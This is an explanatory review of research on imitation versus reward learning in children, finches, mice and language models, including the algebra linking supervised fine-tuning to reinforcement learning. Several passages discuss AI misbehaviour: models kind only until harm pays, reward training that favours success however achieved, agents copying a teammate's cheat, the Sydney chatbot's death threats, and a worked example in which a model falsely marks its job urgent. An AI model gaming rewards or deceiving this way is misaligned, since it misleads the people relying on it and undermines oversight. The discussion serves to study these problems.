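His evidence is that people copy selectively. A teenager is more likely to take up skateboarding if someone she admires does it, and less likely if someone she despises does. The softmax function shows how reward could produce this pattern. Suppose she expects a reward of 0.3 from skateboarding and 0.5 from doing something else. With β = 5, she skateboards about 27% of the time. That rises to 73% if seeing an admired friend skateboard adds 0.4 to the expected reward, and falls to about 5% if seeing someone she despises do it subtracts 0.4. She has watched much the same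 movements in both cases and could describe them equally well. Pretraining has no step that adjusts expected reward in this way. It moves the model towards whatever text comes next, whoever wrote it, although the model can learn which words go with which kind of writer.

Byrnes also applies the argument to a queue, where a man waits a few minutes for ice cream and gets it, and nobody is bothered. An observer with no social drives would learn only facts from watching this, such as that queueing is possible and leads to ice cream. She would join the queue if she wanted ice cream, and presumably push in if that were quicker and had no bad consequences for her. Most people also feel some pull to fit in and follow the norm. Byrnes attributes this pull to innate social drives, including one he elsewhere calls Approval Reward, and argues that observation alone could not have produced it.

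### Why an imitator of people might be kind

If models get their behaviour from human text, they should get much of their character from it too. People who act kindly are seldom waiting for a chance to do harm, so a model that imitates them should usually stay kind when the situation changes. Byrnes uses this argument to explain why current models generally seem nice, and guesses that imitation accounts for 99% of their competent behaviour.

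He thinks RLHF and RLVR affect this inheritance differently. Suppose that, of every 100 patterns of behaviour a model learns in pretraining, 60 are kind and stay kind, 5 are kind only until there is something to gain from harming people, and 35 are rude or incoherent. RLHF can remove the 35, so that about 92% of the remaining patterns stay kind and 8% are kind only conditionally. But raters see only kind answers from both groups and cannot tell them apart, so the ratio remains 12 to 1. RLVR can make the ratio worse, because it rewards success however the model achieves it. Anthropic's password-guessing case is an example.

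Byrnes stresses that imitation does not guarantee good behaviour. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), he discusses Sydney, the 2023 Bing chatbot, which made death threats. He says its developers had used pretraining and SFT but no reinforcement learning. He describes Sydney as badly misaligned, but in a recognisably human way, whereas he expects reinforcement learning to produce the single-minded pursuit of a score.

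Whether a model trained on human text will be kind also depends on which humans it imitates. A commenter on the post objected that training text includes the notebooks of sociopaths and stories about deliberately strange aliens, and that reinforcement learning might combine and exaggerate such patterns. Vaid's experiments give a more concrete reason for caution. Agents that rarely cheated alone often copied a teammate's cheat, so even a model that learned mostly good habits in pretraining may follow a bad example it encounters later.

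Byrnes's argument also separates how a learner acquires a norm from how stable the norm is, which the usual contrast treats together. He agrees that imitation can give a model fairly stable good behaviour, but he thinks people's good behaviour is stable because of reward, since their brains make fitting in and caring about others rewarding in themselves. If he is right, we need to know what a learner was rewarded for, and not only that it learned a norm through reward, to tell whether it will keep to the norm when nobody is looking.

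### Whether all copying comes from reward

The claim that copying always comes from reward in the end is hard to test because it can be made to fit whatever a child does, and so doesn't predict what she will do. If she copies an adult who praises her, the praise explains it. If she copies him after he has left the room, as the children in Lyons and colleagues' experiment did, then perhaps she finds it rewarding to be like him. If she doesn't copy him, a defender of the claim can say she didn't want to.

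The claim becomes testable once someone specifies the reward in advance. If the reward is admiration, children should copy an admired adult more than a disliked one, even when the two seem equally competent. If the reward is approval, they should copy less when they believe nobody will find out. Schmidt and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence against a simple approval account, since three-year-olds were influenced by whether the adult seemed knowledgeable, not by whether he paid them attention. Byrnes could answer that children find it rewarding to do things as knowledgeable people do them. That may be true, but without separate evidence for this reward, he would only be renaming the result.

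Saying that humans "ultimately" learn from reward can also confuse why a capacity exists with how it works. Natural selection, or rewards earlier in life, may explain why children watch other people and want to act like them, but that doesn't mean reward teaches them each thing they copy. In Bandura's Bobo doll experiment, for instance, the consequences affected what children did, not what they had learned.

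The same mistake is easier to see with AI. Companies pretrain models because pretraining makes the models useful, and they would stop if it didn't, but that doesn't make pretraining a form of reinforcement learning.

Byrnes can accept most of this, since in his queue example people learn the facts by observation and want to act on them because of reward. But then a child who learns to queue has learned partly by watching, so it would be misleading to describe her only as a reward learner.

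The difference between hearing and speaking doesn't prove that reward must connect the two, either. A babbling infant hears the sounds she makes, so she can learn which movements produce them. Hearing a word could then suggest the movements for saying it. She might learn this connection through prediction, with reward only keeping her interested in babbling. Byrnes is right that brains have no equivalent of simply outputting the predicted token, but they may still learn to turn observations into actions in a way that partly serves the same purpose.

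### Children as explorers

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) draw a different contrast in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, between passing on what people already believe and finding out what is true. Imitation passes on beliefs, and can include modest generalisation, as when someone who knows that a short ladder reaches one shelf infers that a longer one will reach a higher shelf. Innovation depends on contact with the world, which can show a learner that her beliefs are wrong. They think people need both, so unlike Sutton they don't minimise imitation in children. They also cite over-imitation as a case in which copying gets in the way of understanding.

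The researchers tested the distinction with problems about tools. In one, the task was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The teapot would work, but the ruler is more closely associated with a compass. They measured imitation by asking which object went best with the compass, and innovation by asking which one would work for drawing the circle. They tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models, and gave the models each problem six times with the options in different orders.

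| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes with the tool | Chose the useful object when asked what would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Every model did worse than the children at finding the useful object. The text-davinci-003 model scored far below the 33% expected from guessing, so the association seems to have misled it. However, choosing a teapot from a list of three objects is very different from inventing a tool. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) also point out in *Reasoning about Affordances* that GPT-4 was closer to the children (9.3 percentage points) than the children were to the adults (10.5 points), and that nobody had concluded from this comparison that children struggle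 to innovate.

The other main test used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The words and the machine are new, so a child cannot rely on what others have told her. In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), an earlier version of their paper, Yiu and colleagues report that even four-year-olds experimented without prompting and worked out which objects were blickets. The researchers then described the children's tests and results to language models, which struggled to draw the right conclusions. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found that causal reasoning was also the weakest area for Google's model LaMDA, and suggested that such learning may require the learner to explore on her own initiative. But the models couldn't run their own tests, so these experiments couldn't show whether exploring would have helped them.

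### How newer models do

Later models have closed much of the gap on tools. Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems that asked for a substitute for a missing tool. Each had four options, two of which were associated with the tool but unsuitable. To replace a hammer, for example, the right choice was a saucepan, not a screwdriver or a saw. GPT-4o scored 85% when the researchers instructed it to assess each object before choosing, about the same as 100 British adults, who scored just under 86%. When it had to name an object straight away, it scored at least 12 percentage points lower than the adults. In a second experiment with new participants, the adults scored 88.2% and GPT-4o, again assessing each object, scored 86.0%.

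Adults still scored higher with nine options, at 79.1% to GPT-4o's 71.0%, though in that condition GPT-4o didn't receive the instruction to assess each object. To cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, most adults chose a ruler, while GPT-4o tended to choose a vegetable peeler, explaining that a ruler wasn't sharp enough. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that people may learn what objects can be used for by handling them.

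On the blicket task, models released by 2025 resembled adults more than children. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language models reliably identified the rule when any one of several objects could start the machine, but failed when it took several objects together. Adults have the same bias, whereas young children are more open to rules that require a combination. A model that learned its expectations from adults' writing might well behave like this, although other explanations are possible.

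Gopnik's group has since studied models that could choose their own tests. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked people and six models to find out which of four objects activated a machine, and whether it needed any one of them or all of them together. With 16 possible sets of objects and two rules, there were 32 possible answers. The researchers measured the information in each test as log₂(N before / N after), where N is the number of answers still consistent with the evidence. A test that rules out half the answers gives 1 bit, so five such tests would reduce 32 answers to one.

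In the harder version of the task, the machine needed all the right objects together. GPT-5 found the full answer in 22 of 24 trials (92%), compared with 34 of 51 adults (67%). In the easier version, where any one of those objects was enough, GPT-5 succeeded in all 24 trials and 48 of the 51 adults did (94%). In successful attempts at the harder version, GPT-5 used an average of 10.4 tests and adults used 11.2. The paper stresses that strong models generally remained below the top human performers on the harder version, but those people were selected because they had got everything right. The weakest model, deepseek-chat, solved 1 of 24 trials on the harder version and 11 of 24 on the easier one, so the results support few conclusions about language models as a class.

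Neither of these newer experiments included children, so neither shows that models now match a four-year-old. But together they make it hard to argue that training on text rules out this kind of discovery. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Yiu said that models can summarise conventional wisdom but cannot change or improve on it as a young person can. Language models have since found new results in mathematics, including one on the unit distance conjecture. In a reply to comments on his 2026 post, Byrnes argued that mathematicians could understand such results through concepts they already had. That may make the results less original, but they still added to what people knew.

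Current evidence supports Gopnik's contrast better when the model has no assigned task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps in three simulated environments, with no instructions, and found that open-source models explored little. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current agents vary their behaviour by chance rather than out of curiosity, because trying different things doesn't change what the model has learned about its environment.

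### Exploration, reward and norms

Exploring differs from learning from reward. In the blicket task, a child can learn as much from a machine that stays dark as from one that lights up. A learner rewarded only when the machine lights up would repeat the first combination that worked and might never discover the rule. Exploration fits the reward account better if information or control is rewarding in itself. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), from Gopnik's group, investigates how much control over events influences what children and adults choose to try.

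Samiei and colleagues also found that people learn more from their own tests than from other people's. On the harder version, 69% of adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched a recording of someone else's tests. Another group proposed tests but saw the results of a different person's tests, and only 12% succeeded. This is good evidence that acting and seeing the results can teach an adult more than watching, but it concerns machines whose workings don't depend on what anybody else does.

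Norms depend on other people. A child alone in an empty bakery could try standing in every part of the shop without discovering where the queue starts. Once other customers arrive, she could push in and see who objects, or she could watch where they stand. Yiu and colleagues say that faithful transmission is crucial for language learning and social coordination, so their contrast gives no reason to expect children to discover norms the way they discover how a machine works.

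A four-year-old also has much less to work out than the infants Sutton described. She can already walk, stand still and say "excuse me", so when she watches people queue, she only needs to learn which of these actions to choose and when, not which muscles to use. She can also ask questions and follow instructions. Dupoux and colleagues say that even a toddler with a new toy may try things at random, copy another child or do what an adult tells her, depending on the situation.

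## Reward signals inside imitation in children and animals

Learning from reward could be part of imitation, though the contrast and its reverse both treat the two as alternatives, so that evidence for one counts against the other. Watching somebody choose an action might change a learner much as being rewarded for choosing it would. A learner might also use something like a reward to judge how well she is copying. Experiments with adults give some support to the first possibility, and experiments with songbirds give better support to the second.

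### A demonstration that works like a reward

Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, compared three explanations of how copying combines with learning from reward. Participants repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols and won or lost a point each time. The better symbol won 70% of the time and the worse one 30% in the first experiment (24 people), compared with 60% and 40% in the second (44 people).

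Between their own turns, participants watched another player choose between the same symbols. They saw the choice but not whether it won, and they had to select the same symbol to continue. They believed the other player was the person who had come to the laboratory with them, but a computer generated the choices. A skilled player picked the better symbol 80% of the time, and an unskilled one 20% of the time.

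The first explanation, decision biasing, is that a demonstration nudges the learner's next choice but leaves her opinion of the symbols alone. The second, model-based imitation, is that she works out what the demonstrator prefers and takes this into account when she chooses. The third, value shaping, is that a demonstration directly raises the reward she herself expects from the action:

Q(d) ← Q(d) + αᵢ[1 − Q(d)]

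Here d is the action the demonstrator chose, and αᵢ is the learning rate for demonstrations. This is the ordinary rule for learning from reward with r set to 1, as though the learner had chosen d itself and been rewarded.

Suppose a newcomer to a town expects a reward of 0.2 from joining the end of a queue, and αᵢ is 0.3. Seeing one person join the end raises her expectation to 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44. Seeing a second person do so raises it to 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.608. If she also expects 0.2 from walking straight to the counter, and β is 5, the probability that she queues rises from 50% to about 77% and then to about 88%, although nobody has rewarded her for anything. (The version of the model that fitted best also lowered the expected reward of the option that the demonstrator passed over.)

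Under decision biasing in its original form, with the same rate of 0.3, a demonstration would raise the probability of queueing from 50% to 65%, but only for the next choice. To test this, Najar and colleagues sometimes gave participants several turns in a row after a demonstration. The demonstration still influenced the second turn. Decision biasing could not reproduce this result, but both of the other explanations could, and value shaping matched participants' behavior slightly better.

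Value shaping also fitted people's choices best overall when the demonstrator was skilled. When the demonstrator was unskilled, the best model assumed that participants ignored the demonstrations. Because every participant in the first experiment had watched both kinds of player, its results were mixed until the researchers separated the two conditions. Value shaping also fitted best in a third dataset, from 302 people in an earlier study. The demonstrators in that study were recordings of real players, one noticeably better than the other, but participants copied the better player more than the worse one only when they could see the demonstrator's score on an intelligence test.

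Participants could recognise a skilled player without seeing any results. Najar and colleagues propose that this is because people come to trust a demonstrator who picks what they already think is best. In their model, αᵢ starts at zero, rises with each agreement and falls with each disagreement, and this fitted the first two experiments better than a fixed rate. They acknowledge that starting from zero is unrealistic when imitation is a learner's main source of information, a situation young children are often in.

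The word "reward" describes the arithmetic here, and the experiments do not show that demonstrations feel rewarding. Najar and colleagues point out that in a single-step task, it makes no difference whether a demonstration adds a reward, raises an expected value or raises the probability of a choice. Participants also had to select the demonstrated symbol themselves, so repeating the action might explain part of the effect. It can't explain all of it, because participants also had to match the unskilled player's choices and did not go on copying them.

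The participants in the first two experiments were adults, with average ages between 24 and 26, playing a game with right answers. The results suggest that copying can work through the same expectations as reward, but they don't show whether a three-year-old's copying does. The adults also relied more on their own results than on demonstrations, even though the skilled player chose better than they did.

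### Other people's choices and other people's results

A learner who sees how someone's choice turned out can learn from the result as well as the choice. Suppose the girl in the bakery sees a boy push in, and the shopkeeper sends him to the back. If she learns from his choice, as in value shaping, her expected reward for pushing in rises from 0.2 to 0.44. If she learns from his result at the same rate, and being sent to the back counts as a reward of 0, it falls from 0.2 to 0.14. Only learning from his choice is imitation in the usual sense, since learning from his result is closer to learning from reward, except that the reward is someone else's.

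*Observational reinforcement learning in children and young adults* (Rodriguez Buritica, Eppinger and colleagues, 2024) studied how 30 children aged 8 to 10 and 30 adults aged 18 to 20 learn from results. Each participant first met someone of the same age and sex, whom the researchers introduced as the other player. Participants then chose between pairs of pictures, one of which won 80% of the time and the other 20%. For some pairs, they saw the other player's choice and its result before each of their own choices. For the rest, they saw only their own results. In the researchers' model, the expected reward changes twice per round, after the other player's result and after the participant's own.

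Of the 59 people who finished, 47 did better when they could watch. Adults were more accurate than children, but watching helped both groups by about the same amount. The benefit of watching remained when the researchers compared rounds in which participants had seen the same number of results, so it did not come just from seeing more results.

The researchers found no difference between children and adults in how fast they learned. Both groups changed their expectations much more after results that were better than expected (median learning rate 0.78) than after results that were worse (0.2). Children acted less consistently on what they had learned, with a median β of 1.13, compared with 2.18 for adults. If one picture had an expected reward 0.5 higher than the other, a typical child would choose it about 64% of the time and a typical adult about 75%.

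This is evidence that children can learn from prediction errors about other people's results. It is weaker evidence about copying, because participants saw the choice and the result together. A child who picked the picture that had just won for the other player may have been copying that player or may have learned only that the picture wins. The children were also several years older than those who protest when a puppet breaks a rule.

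Brain scans suggested that people process the two sources of information differently. Prediction errors about participants' own results were more strongly related to activity in the striatum, where many dopamine neurons send their signals, than errors about the other player's results. Vogel and Lockwood (2023), in *Normative Processing Needs Multiple Levels of Explanation*, argue that researchers should distinguish the rule that learning follows from the brain areas it depends on, since social and non-social learning can follow the same rule while using partly different areas.

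### How a young finch copies a song

Zebra finches show most clearly how reward learning can serve imitation. A young male has usually memorised an adult tutor's song by the time he is about 35 days old. He then practises for weeks, and his song reaches its final form at around 90 days. Like the infants Sutton describes, he has no example of the muscle movements he needs, so he finds them by trial and error.

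Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, measured dopamine during this practice in six young male finches. They measured it in Area X, a brain region songbirds use for song. The birds lived with their parents until they were about 47 days old, then apart from other finches. The researchers recorded their singing and dopamine between days 61 and 100. They followed 25 syllables and described each attempt at a syllable with 124 acoustic measurements. An attempt counted as good if it was closer to the bird's eventual adult version than his previous 11 attempts had been on average.

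Dopamine rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. These changes came about a quarter of a second after the syllable began. No tutor was present to approve, and the birds were not fed for singing well, so the standard of success must have been internal.

Kasdin and colleagues found that dopamine depended on how a bird's latest attempt compared with his recent ones, not just on how close it was to his goal. Suppose each attempt gets a score between 0 and 1 for closeness to the final song, and a bird's recent attempts average 0.5. An attempt that scores 0.6 is 0.1 better than expected, so dopamine should rise. Two weeks later his average is 0.7, so an attempt with the same score is 0.1 worse than expected, and dopamine should fall. Dopamine behaved like r − Q, where r is the bird's own evaluation of what he has just sung and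 Q is the evaluation expected from his recent attempts.

Later the same day, a bird's syllables tended to have moved towards the features that had coincided with high dopamine. This fits the idea that dopamine strengthens good attempts, but Kasdin and colleagues say that proving it would require switching dopamine on or off during particular syllables in young birds. In similar earlier experiments on adults, researchers activated dopamine inputs to Area X after high-pitched versions of a syllable, and the birds began to sing that syllable at a higher pitch.

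In *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025) also found that dopamine tracked the quality of each attempt at the song. They report that young finches cannot learn their song properly without dopamine signalling in this region. The birds also need acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, which helps to raise dopamine during singing but did not itself track how good the song was.

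Kasdin and colleagues compared each attempt with the bird's own adult song, not with his tutor's. This is a problem because, if dopamine strengthens whatever comes just before it, the adult song will resemble the attempts that had high dopamine, regardless of what the bird was aiming for. A further analysis partly addresses this. When a bird was adding a feature of his tutor's syllable to his own, attempts that contained the feature came with more dopamine than attempts that lacked it.

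A finch therefore imitates through something very like reinforcement learning. This supports Byrnes's view that a brain needs more than accurate prediction to turn what it hears into behaviour. But reward does not explain everything the bird learns. He memorises the song by listening, mostly before he starts to sing, and without that memory he would have nothing to judge his attempts against as he practises.

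Kasdin and colleagues suggest that people may learn speech and music in a similar way, though they tested only birds. The finches may also be relevant to norms, since they show that an animal can correct itself against a remembered example when nobody is there to reward it. A child who has watched adults queue might likewise compare her own behaviour with theirs. However, finch song is not a norm, because no other bird in these experiments enforced the correct version and the young male did not demand it of anyone else.

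### Learning that does not depend on reward

Dopamine does not always signal reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues measured dopamine release in rats that were learning which neutral signals went together, before any of them had been paired with a reward (*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, 2025). The release still reflected how wrong the rats' predictions were. So a dopamine signal in an imitating animal does not prove that the animal finds imitation rewarding. The finch evidence is stronger because dopamine rose for better attempts and fell for worse ones.

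Animals also repeat actions simply because they have done them before. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied this in mice that had to go left or right for a reward, depending on whether they heard mostly low or high tones. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mice moved and hardly responded to the reward. This response to movement shrank as the mice settled into a regular movement for each sound, and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with an unfamiliar noise.

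Greenstreet and colleagues call this signal an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it predicted that action. Suppose a mouse's tendency to go left after a low sound has a strength of 0.2. If it goes left, the error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. At a learning rate of 0.3, the tendency rises to 0.44, and going left again raises it to 0.608. The numbers match those in the example of value shaping, but nothing in this calculation stands for reward. So when an equation of this form fits people's copying, we can't tell from the fit alone whether they treat a demonstration as a reward or just strengthen a connection between a situation and an action.

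The researchers also tested whether the signal affects learning. Triggering dopamine release in the tail of the striatum when mice made a choice made them more likely to repeat it, but triggering it at the outcome had no detectable effect. Mice that had lost the dopamine neurons supplying this area learned more slowly and never became as accurate as the others.

This kind of learning strengthens mistakes as readily as correct choices, and Greenstreet and colleagues found that it cannot by itself teach an animal which action earns a reward. They propose that ordinary reward prediction errors first make the right action more common, and action prediction errors then make it stable.

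If people learn in a similar way, a girl might first queue because adults smile at her for it, and years later queue because she has always done so in shops, even if nobody smiles at her for it any more. The usual contrast doesn't allow for a disposition that begins with reward and later stops depending on it. Bad habits could persist in the same way, so a child who had often got away with pushing in might keep doing it after it stopped working. However, the evidence comes from mice repeating their own actions, and does not show that watching someone else act has the same effect.

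### Heyes on how children learn norms

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that young children's norms depend only on general learning processes, which people share with many other animals. She is replying to the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, who proposed in the 2000s that humans inherit mental mechanisms specialised for norms. One mechanism detects the local group's rules, and another stores them and makes people want to obey them and punish anyone who doesn't. *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology* (Kelly and Davis, 2017) takes a similar evolutionary approach to explaining how norms change.

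In Heyes's account, a child who gives away a toy and gets a hug becomes more likely to share again. She can also learn by watching another child share and get a hug. Much of the account depends on conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral becomes rewarding because it has often accompanied a reward. For example, if a child has often eaten while seeing other people eat, the sight of eating can become rewarding.

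Heyes uses the same process to explain why children come to follow norms for their own sake. In Victorian Britain, a child who stood up when an adult entered the room would receive smiles and attention. After many repetitions, the feeling of standing up in that setting would itself become pleasant, and the child would stand without expecting a smile. This account directly challenges the claim that a learner trained by reward cares only about the reward. But conditioned rewards usually weaken when the original reward stops completely, so a child might still need occasional approval, or a strong habit, to keep standing up.

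Her explanation of enforcement is simpler still. People and other animals tend to like the familiar and often find the unexpected unpleasant, so a child who sees an adult move a block one way and a puppet move it another way is bothered by the difference. The child has also learned that saying "No!" or "Stop!" changes what others do, so she uses these words. On this view, the child has no rule in mind when she protests. Children learn explicit ideas about what people ought to do later, mostly in middle childhood, through conversation with others.

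Heyes cites evidence that children aged 4 to 13 who heard that a group commonly listened to one kind of music disapproved of a member who preferred another. Some said this wasn't allowed. If children had a mechanism dedicated to rules, they should not so easily mistake what is common for what is required. Heyes also cites studies in which adults rated faces or music and then learned what other people thought. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. These studies concern adults' tastes, though, so they are only indirect evidence about how children learn what is forbidden.

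Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) give reward a similar role in *How we learn social norms*, where they divide the process into three stages. A newcomer first watches other people and guesses the norm, then corrects the guess based on other people's reactions, such as smiles and reprimands, and finally adopts the norm as her own. They base this proposal on earlier research and do not test it.

Hofmans and van den Bos (2022), in *Social learning across adolescence*, separate two easily confused reasons for copying. A diner may order the soup her friend recommends because she thinks it will taste good. She has learned something about the soup, so she should also order it when she eats alone. Or she may order a vegetarian soup because her friends are vegetarians and she wants them to accept her. This is conformity to a norm, and it may disappear when her friends aren't there. Both motives can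 raise the expected reward of an order, so evidence that reward is involved doesn't show whether someone will keep to a norm in private.

### Objections to Heyes's account

The children in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment protested against the puppet more often when the adult had seemed knowledgeable. Familiarity alone cannot explain this, since the actions were equally familiar either way. Heyes also thinks that children copy adults who act without hesitation because copying such adults has earned them approval before, which could explain the difference. A child might object to the puppet because she associates the adult's way with approval. By itself, this explanation is as hard to test as Byrnes's claim that all copying comes from reward.

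Heyes's account makes testable predictions, unlike a general appeal to reward. She suggests first rewarding children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If children protest because of learned expectations, these children should later object when the puppet copies the adult. Researchers could also make the puppet's way of doing things as familiar as the adult's, which should reduce protest. If children are instead enforcing a rule they have inferred, neither change should make much difference.

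Some developmental psychologists defend a position between Heyes's account and the theory she criticises. They think that norms grow out of an inherited capacity for shared intentionality, the ability to form joint goals and think of oneself as part of a "we". They also point out that many experiments controlled for how familiar the actions were. Heyes (2023) accepts this in her response to commentators, *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, but says that these experiments rarely tested shared intentionality against a rival theory that predicted a different result. The controls are evidence against the simplest version of her account, in which a child dislikes anything unfamiliar, but they are weaker evidence against the version that includes past approval, because researchers seldom know what a child's parents have rewarded.

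Another objection is that even if people once had to learn how to think about norms, natural selection should have favoured children who needed less teaching, until the ability became innate. Heyes replies with research on fear. Snakes attract people's attention more readily than flowers do, but once people have learned to fear either one, the fear fades at the same rate. She concludes that evolution changed what people notice and left the way they learn about it much the same. She thinks it did something similar for norms, by making human children more attentive to faces and voices and more sensitive to social rewards. Her view here is close to Byrnes's view of innate social drives.

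Heyes cites a finding that suggests a limit to what reward can teach. People who have lived under institutions that effectively punish stinginess give more in experimental games, but they are no more likely to punish other players who give too little. Heyes takes this as a sign that the institutions trained a behaviour without teaching people that giving is right.

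## Imitation inside the training of AI models

A young finch improves his imitation using something like a reward. Imitation and reward are even more closely related in language models, because the update that trains a model to copy an example can be rewritten, with a little algebra, as a reinforcement learning update. This makes it less clear what it means to say that AI learns from reward and children don't.

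### Imitation written as reward learning

In SFT, each training example pairs a prompt with a demonstrated reply, y\*. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives the reply y to that prompt. Training moves the model's weights in the direction that raises log π(y\*) fastest, which is the gradient:

∇ log π(y\*)

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and each one receives a reward r(y). The average update is the policy gradient:

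E[r(y) ∇ log π(y)]

E stands for the average over replies drawn from the model, so each reply counts in proportion to its probability.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, connect the two formulas. Suppose a reply earns 1 if it matches the demonstration and 0 if it doesn't. Only y\* then contributes to the average, and the policy gradient becomes π(y\*) ∇ log π(y\*). This is the SFT update multiplied by π(y\*). Dividing each reward by the probability of the reply cancels that factor:

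∇ log π(y\*) = E[(1/π(y)) r(y) ∇ log π(y)]

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) amounts to reinforcement learning that rewards the model for matching the demonstrator, with a larger reward the less likely the model was to produce the match.

For example, suppose a model's job on a shared computer is stuck behind others. The model falsely marks the job as urgent with probability 0.90, cancels it with probability 0.09 and waits with probability 0.01. Its developers then train it on a demonstration of waiting.

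The model uses the softmax function to turn scores called logits into probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the logit of the demonstrated reply by 1 minus its probability, and lowers the logit of each other reply by that other reply's probability. The table compares these changes, before they are multiplied by a learning rate, with those made by two kinds of reinforcement learning.

| | False claim of urgency | Cancelling | Waiting |
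|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Imitating a demonstration of waiting | −0.90 | −0.09 | +0.99 |
| Reward for waiting only | −0.009 | −0.0009 | +0.0099 |
| Reward for any finished job | +0.081 | −0.0819 | +0.0009 |

Rewarding the model only when it waits pushes it in the same direction as imitation, but 100 times more weakly, because it waits in only one try out of 100.

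A reward for any finished job goes to false claims as well as waiting. The average reward is then 0.91, and the push on each logit is the reply's probability times the difference between its reward and that average. This is 0.90 × 0.09 = 0.081 for false claims and 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009 for waiting, so training mostly strengthens what the model already did. Waiting becomes slightly less likely, although it earns full reward, because the logit for false claims rises so much more. With a learning rate of 1, one step lowers the probability of waiting from 1% to about 0.94%. At the same learning rate, one step raises it to about 5.7% under imitation and to 1.02% under the reward for waiting only.

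### Where the equivalence stops

The algebra shows that imitation and reinforcement learning can make the same kind of change to a model, so the form of the update cannot explain why one would produce better dispositions than the other. In the example, replacing imitation with a reward for waiting changed only the strength of the update. When false claims were also accepted, the training favoured a different behaviour.

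But the formula describes an average over the replies the model might write, while real reinforcement learning uses only the ones it does write. If the model waits 1% of the time and writes eight replies, there is only about an 8% chance that any of them involves waiting. Otherwise every reply earns 0 from the reward for waiting, and the model learns nothing from GRPO. In SFT the demonstrator supplies the reply, so the model can learn something it would almost never have tried. Wu and colleagues say that their reading of SFT as reinforcement learning serves "solely as a theoretical lens".

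The implied reward is also very narrow. A reply that shows the same patience in different words earns nothing because it doesn't match the demonstration. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, call this single-path dependency. Training on one reply can still make similar replies more likely, because they depend on many of the same weights, which makes the problem less severe. But a demonstration doesn't indicate which features of the reply mattered.

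Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's tendency to memorise examples to the factor 1/π, and propose cancelling it. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies the update by the probability of the demonstrated text (in practice, token by token). In the example, this gives exactly the same weak push as rewarding only waiting. They trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average accuracy on five tests rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with dynamic fine-tuning. On one set of olympiad problems, SFT lowered accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 27.1%.

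Dynamic fine-tuning did less well with medical facts. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 medical questions. SFT raised its average score from 31.4% to 33.4%, but dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 29.2% and overtook SFT only with 100,000 examples. Zhu and colleagues explain that training concentrates more and more on examples to which the model already gives a high probability, while the model drifts from its starting point. When they added a penalty for drifting, the score with 10,000 examples rose to 42.0%.

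These results make sense if 1/π can both help and harm. It gives a surprising demonstration full weight, which a learner needs when the demonstration contains something new. The same weight can be harmful when the model could already solve the problem and the demonstration only phrases the solution differently. Wu and colleagues and Gan and colleagues also say that 1/π makes updates too large. That is true if one estimates the formula from the model's own replies, because a rare match then gets a very large weight. But when training uses the demonstration directly, the push on a single choice's logit never exceeds 1.

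A single training update can also combine imitation and reward. For each question, Gan and colleagues collect one solution from an expert, three from a stronger model and four from the model being trained. They score all eight and compare each score with the group's average, as in GRPO. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one mathematics test from 46.5% to 70.5%, compared with 60.7% for SFT and 66.0% for GRPO. It is unclear whether the resulting model learned by copying or by reward.

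### Patel on imitation as very short reinforcement learning

During their interview, Patel suggested to Sutton that imitation gives a model a good "prior", a stock of reasonable approaches that lets it get some answers right, which reinforcement learning (RL) can then reward. Sutton disagreed. Patel (2025) then went further in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, writing, "Imitation learning is just short horizon RL." On this view, each token is a whole episode, in which the model guesses the next token and receives a reward in proportion to how well it predicted it.

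In Wu and colleagues' formula, a correct guess counts for more the less likely the model was to make it. Suppose a model gives the writer's next word, "queue", a probability of 0.2. If the model guessed the word and earned a reward of 1 for a match, it would be right a fifth of the time. Each correct guess would have to count five times as much for the average update to equal that of pretraining.

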